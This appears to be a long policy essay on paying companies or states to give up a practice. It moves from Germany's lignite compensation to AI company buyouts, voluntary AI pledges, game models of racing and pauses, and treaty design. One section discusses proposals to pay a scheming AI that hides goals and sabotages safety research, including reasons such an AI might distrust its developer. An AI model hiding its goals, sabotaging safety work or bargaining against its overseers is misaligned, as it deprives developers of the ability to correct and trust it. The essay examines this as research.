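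Lignite, a soft brown coal, is not worth transporting far, so each plant depends on a nearby mine. Two companies, RWE and LEAG, controlled 90% of the lignite capacity. A competitive auction would have needed more bidders, so the government negotiated with them and agreed to pay €2.6 billion to RWE and €1.75 billion to LEAG, or €4.35 billion in total. The law gives a closing date for each plant, and a contract that parliament approved in January 2021 sets out the other terms.

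The German government wanted a contract because it feared lawsuits. According to *Coal Phase-Out in Germany* (2020), a post on an energy law blog, the power company Uniper had threatened to claim €1 billion from the Netherlands over its coal ban. The claim would have been made under the Energy Charter Treaty, which lets foreign investors take governments to international arbitration. RWE and LEAG agreed not to bring such claims. A campaign report summarized in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Coal Ransom* argues that they received unusually high compensation for this waiver, and that the German government admitted it was an important factor.

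The payments also needed approval from the European Commission, which polices subsidies to companies in the EU. RWE's first instalment was due on 31 December 2020, the day it closed its first unit, but the Commission did not approve the deal until December 2023. RWE's *European Commission approves compensation for early phase-out of coal* (2023) reports that by then the company had shut five power plant units and stopped making lignite briquettes. It had not yet received any money. Few holders would dismantle so much before being paid, but RWE could sue under its contract, and the law required the closures.

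The government is due to pay RWE its last instalment on 31 December 2029, but RWE may run its three newest units until 31 March 2030. Once the government has made that payment, only the law stops RWE from running them for longer. A payer that could not legislate would have to hold back some of the money until the units had closed.

Those three units were originally allowed to run until the end of 2038. In October 2022 RWE agreed to the earlier date without extra compensation. In return, two older units could stay open for 15 more months during the energy crisis, when electricity prices were exceptionally high. The government also shortened the payment schedule from 15 years to 10. The contract allowed changes only by mutual agreement, so neither side could hold up the other by imposing new terms.

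### Would the plants have closed anyway?

Many critics thought Germany was paying for closures that would have happened without a deal. Thirteen of RWE's sixteen installations had opened by the mid-1970s, and the price of carbon emissions was rising. ClientEarth's *No money for old lignite* (2019) records that much of civil society thought compensation was legally and economically unnecessary. RWE told the Commission that without the deal it would have burned lignite until the middle of the century.

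Germany's first estimate of RWE's lost profits was €1.525 billion in present value, against compensation worth €1.337 billion. But that estimate assumed total operating lives of 48 to 70 years for RWE's plants. According to the European Commission's *State Aid SA.53625 (2020/N)* (2021), leaving out four units that were due to close after 2030 reduced the estimate to €0.64 billion, less than half of the compensation.

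During the energy crisis, the average wholesale price of electricity in Germany rose from €30.5 per megawatt-hour in 2020 to €235.4 in 2022. A new estimate in December 2022 put the lost profits at €2.2 billion, even though it covered only units closing by March 2025 and only their profits up to the end of 2026. That was more than the compensation, which was now worth €1.7 billion. ClientEarth objected that if losses on these units justified the whole payment, the money would do nothing to bring the later closures forward.

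Some local energy companies went further and argued that the prospect of compensation had kept old plants open, much as a fishing boat owner might keep a boat while waiting for a buyback. The German law limited this problem because an operator that closed a plant ahead of schedule still received the full compensation. Once the sum was fixed, RWE had no reason to keep a loss-making plant open just to be paid for closing it, though it may have had one during the negotiations.

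Germany later agreed to a different method for LEAG. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG* explains that LEAG receives money for fixed costs such as support for its workers, but a formula will determine its lost profits when each plant closes. If carbon prices have made the plant unprofitable by then, Germany pays less. This reduces the risk of paying for a closure that would have happened anyway, but LEAG knows only the maximum it can receive. Its plants will close between 2028 and 2038, and its part of the agreement could not take effect until the Commission approved it in November 2025, according to Energie-Chronik's *Agreement on ending lignite-fired power generation can finally come into force* (2025).

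### The price of an AI company

Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was seeking new funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. A payer could end one kind of development without buying the whole company. But if giving up its next generation of models cost OpenAI even a tenth of that value, the price would be at least $140 billion, well over twenty times what Germany agreed to pay for lignite. The loss would probably be more than a tenth, since investors are paying mostly for what they expect from future models.

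A price that rises by more than half in six months is also hard to set in a contract. If approval took three years, as it did for RWE, either side might regret the price before the deal began. A formula like LEAG's could adjust the price, but it would have to rely on forecasts by people with an interest in the result. Germany's accountants could use market prices for electricity and carbon several years ahead, whereas nobody trades contracts on the profits of an AI model that doesn't exist yet.

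### Staff who leave and firms that succeed them

A lignite plant cannot move away from its mine, but AI researchers can take what they know to another company. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, for example.

California, where several frontier developers have their headquarters, generally does not enforce agreements that bar employees from working for a competitor. The law makes an exception for owners who sell their business, so a payer that bought the whole company might be able to bind its founders. A company's promise to stop would not qualify. The payer could instead offer researchers a salary for each year they stayed out of frontier work. They could still return to it, but they would lose the next payment.

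A contract also binds only those who sign it. The founders could start a new company, or the developer could sell its chips and code to a buyer who had made no such promise. This was a smaller problem in Germany because the deal named the plants to be closed. The amended contract in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Drucksache 21/2360* lists them in an annex and describes their final closure as its core. An AI contract could similarly list chips and model weights and forbid the developer to sell them unless the buyer accepts the same restrictions, but it could not list a company that did not exist yet.

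Germany also planned to cancel emission allowances equal to the emissions it saved, so that other polluters could not use them. The AI equivalent would be to keep the developer's chips from its rivals.

### Paying a competitor to stay out

If the payer is another AI company, American competition law is a serious obstacle. The leading case on such payments is *FTC v. Actavis* (2013). Solvay held a patent on AndroGel, a testosterone gel, and sued Actavis, which wanted to sell a generic version. In the settlement, Actavis agreed to stay out of the market until 2015, more than five years before the patent expired, and Solvay agreed to pay it an estimated $19–30 million a year for nine years. The companies said the money was for marketing services.

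The Federal Trade Commission argued that Solvay was sharing its monopoly profits with a rival in return for less competition. The Supreme Court ruled that such a settlement can break competition law even if its restrictions stay within what the patent might have covered. It did not presume that all such payments are illegal, so judges have to look at the size of the payment, how it compares with the cost of the lawsuit, and whether there is another convincing reason for it.

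An AI company that paid a rival to stop training models would probably be in a weaker legal position than Solvay, which had a patent that might have lawfully kept Actavis out of the market. When no patent is involved, courts usually treat an agreement between competitors to leave a market as illegal, however good the reasons for it.

The companies could argue that they were preventing a disaster, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in 1978. The National Society of Professional Engineers had banned its members from competing on price, and argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court ruled that Congress had already chosen competition, and that an industry could not justify restricting it by arguing that competition was dangerous. AI companies would therefore be wise to get an exemption from Congress first.

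Less ambitious cooperation carries less risk under competition law. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, notes that the Justice Department weighs the benefits and harms of qualifying joint ventures and shared standards case by case, but that regular meetings between AI companies to set safety standards may raise concerns. A foundation that sells no AI would face less risk as the payer, unless AI companies financed it. The federal government is not subject to competition law, so it would be the safest payer in this respect.

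### When a later legislature breaks the promise

A developer paid by the government has to worry that a later Congress will change its mind. *United States v. Winstar* (1996) arose from such a reversal. In the 1980s many American savings banks were failing, and regulators did not have enough money to cover their depositors' losses. They persuaded healthier banks to take over failing ones by promising that the buyers could count goodwill, an intangible asset, towards the capital they had to hold.

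In 1989 Congress tightened the rules, and much of this capital no longer counted. Regulators seized two of the three banks in the case for having too little capital. The government argued that it could not have promised to leave the law unchanged. The Supreme Court agreed that Congress was free to change the law, but held that the government had to pay damages because it had, in its contracts, taken on the risk of such a change.

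For an abandonment deal, *Winstar* suggests a promise that courts can enforce: the government would pay the developer a stated sum if a new law took away what the developer was due. The government should not promise never to regulate the developer again, and Congress would remain free to change the law if the government paid. The banks in *Winstar* waited seven years for the ruling and then still had to prove how much they had lost, so a contract that fixed the sum in advance would be worth more to the developer.

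A federal agency generally cannot commit money that Congress has not yet approved, so a contract for yearly payments may make each payment depend on the next year's budget. The developer would then have little basis to sue if the money never came. Congress could solve this by providing the whole sum at the start and placing it in a trust account.

A government could also write its obligation to pay into a statute. In 2010 Congress promised to cover part of health insurers' losses on new insurance markets, then refused to fund the payments. Insurers claimed about $12 billion, and in *Maine Community Health Options v. United States* (2020), the Supreme Court held that the law had obliged the government to pay even without that funding. An AI developer promised payment under a similar law would have a good claim, though it might spend years in court before being paid.

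### When a ban requires compensation

A government has less reason to pay a company to give up a practice if it can ban the practice without compensation. In Germany, whether the state had to compensate the owners of power plants it closed depended on how courts would read the constitutional protection of property. RWE argued that closing plants with unlimited operating licences required adequate compensation. Its critics replied that the constitution does not protect future profits and that most of the plants had long since paid for themselves. They cited a 2018 paper by the German parliament's research service, which concluded that the state could in principle close such older plants without paying.

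The US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use. If the government seized a developer's chips, it would almost certainly owe their value. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins that growers had to hand over to the government, the Supreme Court confirmed that this protection covers movable goods.

When the government only bans a use of property, courts usually decide whether it must pay by weighing how much the owner loses, what the owner could reasonably have expected when investing, and what kind of action the government has taken. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), traders received nothing when the government banned the sale of eagle feathers they had acquired legally, partly because they could still keep the feathers. Owners of land that loses all its economic value have a stronger claim, but the Supreme Court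 has said that owners of commercial goods should expect that new rules might make their goods worthless.

A ban on training models above a certain size would probably require no compensation, since the developer would keep its chips and could use them for other work. It is harder to predict whether an order to delete existing model weights would require compensation, because the government would not take the weights for itself, but the developer would lose them entirely.

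Even a government that expects to win in court may prefer to pay. Suppose the holder in the running example would challenge a ban and continue the practice during a two-year court case. The payer would lose 10 + 9 = 19. If there is also a 30% chance that the court would order compensation worth 50 today, the payer's expected loss rises to 34. The holder expects 9.5 from two more years of the practice and 15 from the court, for a total of 24.5. Ignoring legal fees, both sides gain from a settlement between 24.5 and 34. The threat of a ban reduces the price well below the 50 that a holder would want if it were free to refuse.

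### Pledges without payment

AI companies have also promised restraint without being paid. OpenAI's 2018 charter said that if another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AI as capable as humans, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival qualified, and the charter set no penalty for deciding that none did. The promise cost little in 2018, but keeping it would cost a company worth over a trillion dollars far more.

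Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped this pledge to avoid slowing down, and that under its new policy it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This can be read as time inconsistency, though Anthropic may also have learned more about its rivals since making the pledge. Nobody was paying Anthropic to keep the pledge, so it lost no payment by dropping it.

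On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, each company agrees to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor and set up an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI.

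A pledge is easier to sign if it takes effect only when every competitor has signed. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) studied such a pledge, under which the first company to build extremely profitable AI would donate part of its profits. Companies would then have less to lose by coming second, and so less reason to neglect safety. In their model, companies rarely want to withdraw once they learn who is ahead. But Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

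In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support the tools needed to slow AI development. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that experts think no company can credibly slow down alone, because it could fall behind less careful rivals.

Neither this statement nor the accord includes an offer to pay a developer to stop. The closest proposal is MIRI's suggestion that governments buy AI chips or pay chip owners to accept monitoring, but this is not an offer to pay a particular developer to give up its business.

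### What one company's restraint achieves

Gan's model gives an idea of what a payer would get by buying out a single company. In the model, three AI companies each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. The period covered starts when AI can automate AI engineering and ends when AI is better than human scientists in every field. The first company to finish has the best chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any company would ruin all three.

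Waiting gives safety research more time. A company will accept another month of delay only if this reduces the total danger by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves a company's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of what the industry stands to gain. With three companies, r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, this comes to about 8.3%. If a rule delayed all the companies together, a month's delay would be worth accepting for a reduction of just 0.25%, because no company would gain or lose a lead. A company acting alone also counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds.

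In the main scenario, the companies spend half of their computing power on research into capabilities, finish in 18 months and have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. Under the best common rule, they would spend only 0.06%, take 69 months and reduce the risk to 6%. Gan then lets one company slow down alone while the other two respond as suits them:

| Share spent on capability research | Risk if one company adopts it | Risk if all three adopt it | Part of the common rule's benefit that one company achieves |
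|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

When one company slows to 0.06%, the other two cut their own share from 50% to 35%. Speed is worth less to them because they have one fewer serious competitor, but they still compete with each other.

These figures are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set κ so that the companies would choose to spend half of their computing power on research. In the model, each company also keeps the same share throughout, whereas a real company could speed up when it saw a rival stop. The result that one company acting alone achieves much less than a common rule is more believable than the exact 27%.

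Better safety work alone doesn't solve the problem either. If all three companies raised the share of computing power they use for safety from 5% to 25%, they would also race faster, so the risk would fall only to about 54%. Gan therefore expects the White House accord to reduce the danger somewhat without slowing anyone down.

The model implies that the order of the buyouts affects their price. If stopping all three companies were worth 100, stopping the first would be worth about 27, and stopping the other two would be worth the remaining 73. The last company to sign could therefore ask for far more than the first. A payer could avoid this by making every payment depend on all three signing by the same date, but it would then have to abandon the deal if one refused. A law that bound all three would prevent a single company from blocking the deal.

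### Paying an AI system to cooperate

Some researchers have proposed making such deals with AI systems themselves. An AI might secretly have goals its developer did not intend, and sabotage safety research to protect them. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes paying such an AI to stop the sabotage, reveal its real goals and report any security weaknesses it has found.

The proposal is meant for AIs with no more than about a 1% chance of gaining lasting control over the future. Such an AI would soon be replaced by a more capable one, which might not share its goals. Suppose it sees a 1% chance of getting everything it wants by resisting and a 20% chance that humans would pay as promised. It would then do better to accept any payment worth more than a twentieth of everything it wants. A more powerful AI might have a 50% chance of success, and no payment would be enough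 if it still saw only a 20% chance of receiving it.

The AI has good reason to doubt that it would be paid. It is not a legal person, so it cannot sign a contract or sue. It also has to take the irreversible step first. Once it admits that its goals differ from its developer's, the developer can retrain it and keep the information. The AI may not remember the negotiation, while the developer has a full record.

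Redwood Research suggests that the developer donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had cooperated. Under this arrangement, the AI would have to trust the trustees more than the developer. Because the law was not designed to make trustees serve an AI, Redwood Research would also choose trustees who care about the task.

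*Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* uses ordinary contracts instead, an idea it credits mainly to a discussion with Professor Gabriel Weil. The developer signs a separate contract with each of several people whom the AI trusts. Each person publicly recommends that AIs work for the developer, and the developer promises to pay that person if the AI cooperates. Each person also promises the AI to spend the money as it asks. If the developer doesn't pay, the person can sue. No court would enforce the person's promise to the AI, so the AI would want the contracts spread among several people, preferably in different countries.

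The hardest objection, from a reader of the proposal, is that the AI cannot easily check that the contracts exist, because its developer controls much of what it sees and could show it forged documents. The proposal's author has no clever solution, but thinks an AI that can browse the internet and talk to people would be harder to fool. That freedom would also make the AI harder to monitor. Other readers worried that AIs skilled at manipulation would get the best deals, or that people who felt bound by such promises could be blackmailed.

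One reader wanted to delay payment until people could reliably detect an AI that was trying to cause a catastrophe, and suggested letting the people who had signed the contracts decide when that point had been reached. The author agreed that AIs should not control large resources before then, but was willing to make small payments earlier, such as giving $100 to a charity at the request of Anthropic's model Claude, to establish a record of keeping promises.

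## Paying a state to forgo advanced AI

When a government pays a foreign state to forgo advanced AI, no court will make either one keep the agreement. The state that stops developing advanced AI may also lose the power it would need to make the other government pay.

In most proposals the payer is the United States, perhaps with allies, and the holder is China or a group of smaller states. The holder might limit its AI industry or give up training frontier models.

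### What the payer could offer

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, by Clare, Manning and Dennis, summarizes a report from GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. It groups what a leading AI country could share into inputs for building AI, access to finished systems, and money. Inputs could include subsidized cloud computing, data and training for engineers. Money could come from a fund that buys shares in AI companies and pays the dividends to other countries. Many who call for such sharing want to help poorer countries, but a leading state could also offer it only to countries that adopt common safety rules, or use it to make losing an AI race seem less damaging.

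Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* comes close to an abandonment deal. A coalition of states, probably led by the United States, would regulate AI at home and keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. Members would share the benefits of AI to compensate for the burden of regulation. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues likewise mentions security and access to AI infrastructure as reasons to join. It also cites the International Science and Technology Center, which from 1994 kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work. An AI treaty would put many researchers out of work, so a payer might want to fund something similar.

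The payer could also offer military protection, or defences against cyberattacks and biological weapons. It could give the holder a say in how the payer tests its models, or even a veto over building them.

An offer has little value to a state that expects to get the same thing without a deal. Clare and colleagues note that people in over 150 countries have downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times, and that the price of using advanced models is falling fast. A state that expects cheap access in two years will not give up much for access today.

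A payer can offer a state benefits alone or a share of power as well. A medical AI system makes the recipient better off without giving it much more power over the payer, whereas a copy of a frontier model's weights may give it a great deal more. The distinction is not sharp, since enough money also brings power. But a state that gives up its own frontier programme may insist on a share of power, because benefits alone would leave it dependent on the payer's goodwill.

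| Payment | Can the payer take it back? | Effect on the holder's power |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Not easily | Small, unless the sum is very large |
| Use of a model on the payer's servers | At any moment | Small while the payer monitors use |
| Chips on the holder's territory | Only by force | Large, since the holder could train models |
| A copy of model weights | No | Large |
| Military protection | Yes, and the holder may find out only in a war | Large while the promise holds |
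| A veto over the payer's AI projects | Yes, by ignoring it | Large while the payer respects it |

Access that the payer can cut off is like a yearly instalment, except that the holder has to trust the payer every day. Giving the holder chips and weights would reassure it much more, but they could help it rebuild the programme it agreed to abandon.

### Ordinary ways to build trust

The two sides could start with small steps that either can reverse. For example, China might halt a training programme without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the United States stopped paying. This protects China, but it also keeps it easy to restart, as North Korea's freeze did.

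The payer could build a record by first making smaller promises about AI and keeping them. An international body could verify both that the holder has stopped and that the payer has delivered the benefits. The parties could ratify a treaty that states the penalty for a breach. They could also place assets with a third party, which would hand them to the other side if their owner broke the deal, but this would give each side an incentive to make false accusations.

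All these measures make a breach easier to detect or increase the penalty for it. They depend on the other parties still being able to impose that penalty when a breach occurs.

### The decisive-advantage objection

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could reassure its rivals if it alone had very powerful AI. They define a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to get one's way across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. The prospect of such an advantage leads to an objection against paying for restraint:

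1. If the holder stops developing AI and the payer continues, the payer will pull far ahead.
2. A large enough lead in AI would give the payer a decisive advantage.
3. A state with a decisive advantage could stop paying, or do something much worse, without suffering for it.
4. A promise is credible only if its maker will still find it worth keeping when the time comes.
5. The holder can foresee all of this before it signs.

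The holder should therefore ignore anything the payer promises to deliver after it has won. Much of what the payer can offer, such as new medicines and a share of vast future wealth, would exist only then.

The objection matters even if a decisive advantage is unlikely. Suppose the payer promises 7.5 a year, but each year there is a 10% chance that it gains such an advantage and stops paying for good, and that by then the holder can no longer resume. The promised payments are then worth 7.5 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) = 39.5. This is less than the 50 the holder would give up, so the holder would refuse anything below 9.5 a year. At a yearly chance of 5%, the payments are worth 51.7, and the holder would narrowly accept. These figures count only the lost money, but a government might worry more about its survival.

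Patell and Guest doubt that AI would make a decisive advantage possible. The leading state would have to reduce the harm it could expect from retaliation, including nuclear retaliation, to a level it could bear, which would take several difficult technical achievements at once. But fear of such an advantage could by itself lead a rival government to refuse a deal, and if that government is frightened enough, it might attack before the leading state gains the advantage.

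A winning government that broke its word would damage its reputation, and it might prefer leading willing partners to ruling by force. Patell and Guest think this deterrent is real but probably too weak to make a promise credible by itself. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries might be unable to.

Keeping the promise might also cost the winner very little because, as Patell and Guest point out, sums that look huge today could seem trivial to a country with powerful AI. This makes money a weak deterrent, but a winner with only slight goodwill could still afford to pay. The holder would then be relying on the goodwill of people it may never have met, since governments change, and those who stay in office may want different things once nobody can stop them.

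To show that it means well, a payer has to accept a penalty that it would suffer only if it abused its position. Spending money now is not enough, because a government that planned to dominate others would gain even more from being left alone until it was ready, and so would be at least as willing to spend the same amount. Yearly spending that continues however the payer behaves has the same weakness.

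### Paying early and giving up control of assets

If the payer hands over the whole price at the start, the holder no longer has to trust it to pay. But the payer then has to trust the holder to keep its side of the deal, as Britain had to trust Spain, and the holder still has no protection if the payer wins and wants more than its money back. The payer also has to pay out of its present wealth instead of the much larger wealth it expects from AI.

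Shares in the payer's AI companies would address part of this, because their value would grow as the payer pulled ahead. But the payer's government could cancel the shares by law. Model weights and chips on the holder's territory would be much harder to take back, but they would make the holder a stronger rival. Defensive tools may be the best compromise. Better protection against cyberattacks, for example, would limit what a winner could do to the holder, and it wouldn't help the holder much in building frontier models. Missile defences are riskier, because they could weaken the nuclear deterrence both sides rely on.

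The payer could also deposit its own assets with a third party and forfeit them if it turned against the state it was paying. Patell and Guest see three difficulties. If the payer gets the assets back on a set date, it can wait until then to attack. A deposit large enough to matter to a country with powerful AI may be larger than any politician would accept today. Such a country might also take the deposit back by force.

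Their most promising answer is for the United States to deposit many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely. It would never need them back, so it could not wait for their return before breaking its promise. The host could destroy the chips at the first sign of an attack, so to keep them the United States would have to overpower the host and its rival at the same moment. But a large share of its chips would have to be abroad, or it could manage with those at home. The United States would also have to trust the host not to demand favours for leaving the chips switched on.

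Patell and Guest consider removing the option of domination, for instance with AI systems that refuse to help attack other countries. Developers cannot yet make a model refuse reliably. Rivals would also need to know that no secret model existed, and that the approved models would not build a successor that lacked the restriction. Even a system that obeyed the restriction might, in ordinary research, produce something its owner could turn into a weapon.

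### Joint control of chips and Plan A

Each side could instead keep its chips at home and let the other side disable them, so that a country that destroyed the other's computing power would have to expect to lose its own. This arrangement is part of Plan A, a scenario that the AI Futures Project presents as a recommendation rather than a forecast. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. They pause frontier development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Inspectors count the chips, training takes place only in audited data centres, and research is open to everyone.

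This arrangement lets the weaker side punish the winner as long as the winner's power depends on chips. It does not take back weapons or discoveries that the chips have already produced, so it has to be in place before either side is far ahead.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a blog critique, objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes before they reach that point. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning on the job. American regulators want to ban it but Chinese regulators do not, so the two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until China agrees that both countries will ban it. Governments may not want to put their economies at each other's mercy on those terms. The country that depended less on AI chips might even gain by destroying everyone's chips, and an unstable leader might do so for reasons unrelated to AI.

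Another argument in the critique is that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect missiles in the air, whereas the sign that AI development had become dangerous might be a disputed judgment by experts. A member of the Plan A team replied that the scenario was still clearly better than the present situation, and that the team would welcome a better way to settle disputes.

### When both sides stop

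The objection's first premise fails if the payer also stops developing advanced AI. Neither side then pulls ahead during the pause, so the state being paid has less reason to fear that the payer will become powerful enough to break its promises. However, the payer has to give up its own progress as well as whatever it pays.

A joint pause can also compensate one side without an explicit payment. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Plan A would attract China by giving it access to algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier. He thinks Washington would reject the deal for the same reasons. Beijing would see a version that kept a decisive American lead as containment.

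China may also think it does not need a deal. The critique of Plan A puts the American lead at about eight months and is unsure whether it will grow, or whether the Chinese government would see a growing lead as a mortal danger. The reply from the Plan A team concedes that this would weaken China's reason to sign, but adds that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to sign. When the two countries are this close, it may be unclear which should pay the other.

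### Why the time to respond shrinks during a pause

Each country still has to worry that the other is advancing in secret. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) extends the model of racing companies to two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind it. The follower advances by doing its own research and by learning from the leader. If the leader halts and the follower doesn't, the follower has less to learn from the leader as the gap closes, so catching up takes 12 months instead of six.

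Suppose both countries pause but keep adding chips, doubling their computing power every six months. A follower that starts cheating later has the same models but more chips. It needs 12 months to catch up if it cheats from the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it starts after one year, and 5.7 months if it starts after two. After two years, the leader therefore has less than half the original time to discover the cheating and restart its own programme, even though its lead appears unchanged.

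Gan assigns values to the outcomes to find out how long both countries would keep to the pause. For each country, survival is worth 1 and full control over what follows is worth another 4. They share control equally if both pause or both develop AI. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if only one develops AI and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

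| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It advances and the other does not respond in time | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing its AI, whether or not the other does, so both race. With monitoring, a country that cheats and is caught in time ends up in a race worth 1.0, while successful cheating is worth 3.2. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of being caught in time is at least 32%, because its expected value is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is the payoff from complying. This is a modest standard, since monitoring could miss 68% of attempts and still deter cheating.

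If monitors would discover cheating at an average rate of m times a month, the chance that they do so within w months is

1 − e^(−mw)

To reach 32%, mw must be at least 0.383. Monitoring at rate m costs each country 27m, and neither will spend more than the 1.5 it gains when both pause instead of racing. So m can be at most 1.5 / 27 = 0.056, and w must be at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.9 months in month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the pause is worth.

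In Gan's simulations, a three-year pause becomes about a third safer if the follower also has to match the leader's safety research and inspectors verify this. Reducing the 10% risk by that proportion raises the value of pausing to 2.6, and cooperation can last until month 25.5. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation can last until month 31.8, when too little of the pause is left for a cheat to catch up before the planned restart. If monitoring costs twice as much, the pause cannot start. If the leader needs two months to restart after discovering cheating, cooperation ends in month 10.9.

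These dates depend on assumed payoffs, and Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control. Gan also treats being overtaken during the pause as decisive, although in the simulation the leader still reaches the final level of AI first after restarting. Even when cooperation would be worthwhile, the countries may still race, because each does best to race if it expects the other to.

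The results also depend on how dangerous a race would be. The AI Futures Project's figures imply an 80% chance of catastrophe in a race. With a risk that high, the leader would rather let the follower cheat than race, so its threat to restart is not credible. After about six months of safety research, the risk falls enough to make the threat credible, but cooperation then lasts only until month 10.4.

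A pause would be harder to sustain between close rivals. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and the two could not agree to pause at the original cost of monitoring.

### Adding a payment to Gan's model

Gan's model does not include a one-off payment, but one can be added to the same figures. Suppose the two countries decide at regular reviews whether to continue the pause, and the leader offers the follower 0.3, a fifth of what each country gains from it. The payment's effect depends on when the follower receives it and what the follower has to do to keep it.

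| How the leader pays 0.3 | Last month in which cooperation works |
|---|---|
| No payment | 18.9 |
| Once, at the start of the pause | 18.9 |
| At each review, whatever the follower does next | About 12 |
| After each review period, if the follower has complied | Never |
| The same, but from money already in a trust account | About 30 |

An upfront payment might persuade a reluctant follower to sign, but as in the resumption condition, it does not affect what the follower does later.

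An unconditional payment at each review does harm because it reduces what the leader will spend on monitoring without making the follower any less tempted to cheat. After paying 0.3, the leader will spend only 1.2 on monitoring, which is enough to detect cheating only while the follower needs at least 8.6 months to catch up.

A promise to pay the follower after it has complied makes the follower less likely to cheat but the leader more likely to, because a leader that breaks out saves the promised 0.3 as well as gaining control. Deterring the leader would take monitoring at a rate of 0.051 a month, but the leader would pay for only 0.044. A smaller promise of 0.1 would work and would extend cooperation to about month 22. In this example, the decisive-advantage objection therefore limits how much a payer can credibly promise but does not reduce it to zero.

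A trust account removes the leader's extra reason to cheat, because the leader loses the 0.3 whether it keeps the agreement or breaks out. This assumes the leader cannot seize the account if it breaks out. The payment helps only because the follower needs closer watching than the leader later in the pause. If the two were equals, both would need the same watching, and the payment would just leave the payer with less to spend on watching.

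No payment in the table changes how quickly a cheat could catch up. To slow a cheat down, the leader would have to pay the follower for different conduct, such as buying fewer chips. If computing power did not grow during the pause, the time to respond would not shrink. Gan finds that if computing power doubled every three months instead of every six, cooperation would end in month 10.9. The leader could also pay for the follower's inspections or safety research.

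Plan A relies more on slowing the discovery of better algorithms and lets computing power grow. A participant in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement suggested relying more on tight limits on the supply of chips instead, and guessed that this could often gain 15 to 30 years. In Gan's model, such limits would also make a pause easier to keep.

### How a state could leave

A government is more likely to sign an agreement that it can leave, but the right to leave weakens its promise to the other side. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft treaty requires a state to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing. During that time, the treaty's governing council and technical staff may make sure that the state does not keep the capacity to pursue superintelligence, and the state must cooperate. A state that left lawfully would therefore find it hard to restart, which should discourage it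 from leaving just to resume that work.

The procedure may be hardest to use against the two most important members, the United States and China. At first they would be the only members of the council, which decides unanimously, so if one of them withdrew, it might block the measures against itself. The other could still impose sanctions or, as a last resort, use the cyberattacks and military strikes that the draft permits.

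*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) proposes easier terms. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would work out when states could safely relax the limits. If the members could not agree on its conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A state could leave earlier, with four months' notice, because of extraordinary events.

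Finke has in mind a country outside the agreement that suddenly acquires enough chips to compete. Developers have built a frontier data centre in as little as four months, so a longer notice period might let the outsider get ahead. If no outsider could compete, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. Earlier treaties suggest why. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 under a clause about extraordinary events, and many states still reject North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

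| | Planned end | Early exit | What happens to the leaver's chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | No fixed date, with a review every three years | 12 months' notice | The council may remove its capacity for superintelligence |
| Finke's proposal | After five years, or seven with an extension | Four months' notice after extraordinary events | It keeps them |
| Plan A | Development restarts in 2040 | Bargaining, backed by threats | The other side can destroy them |

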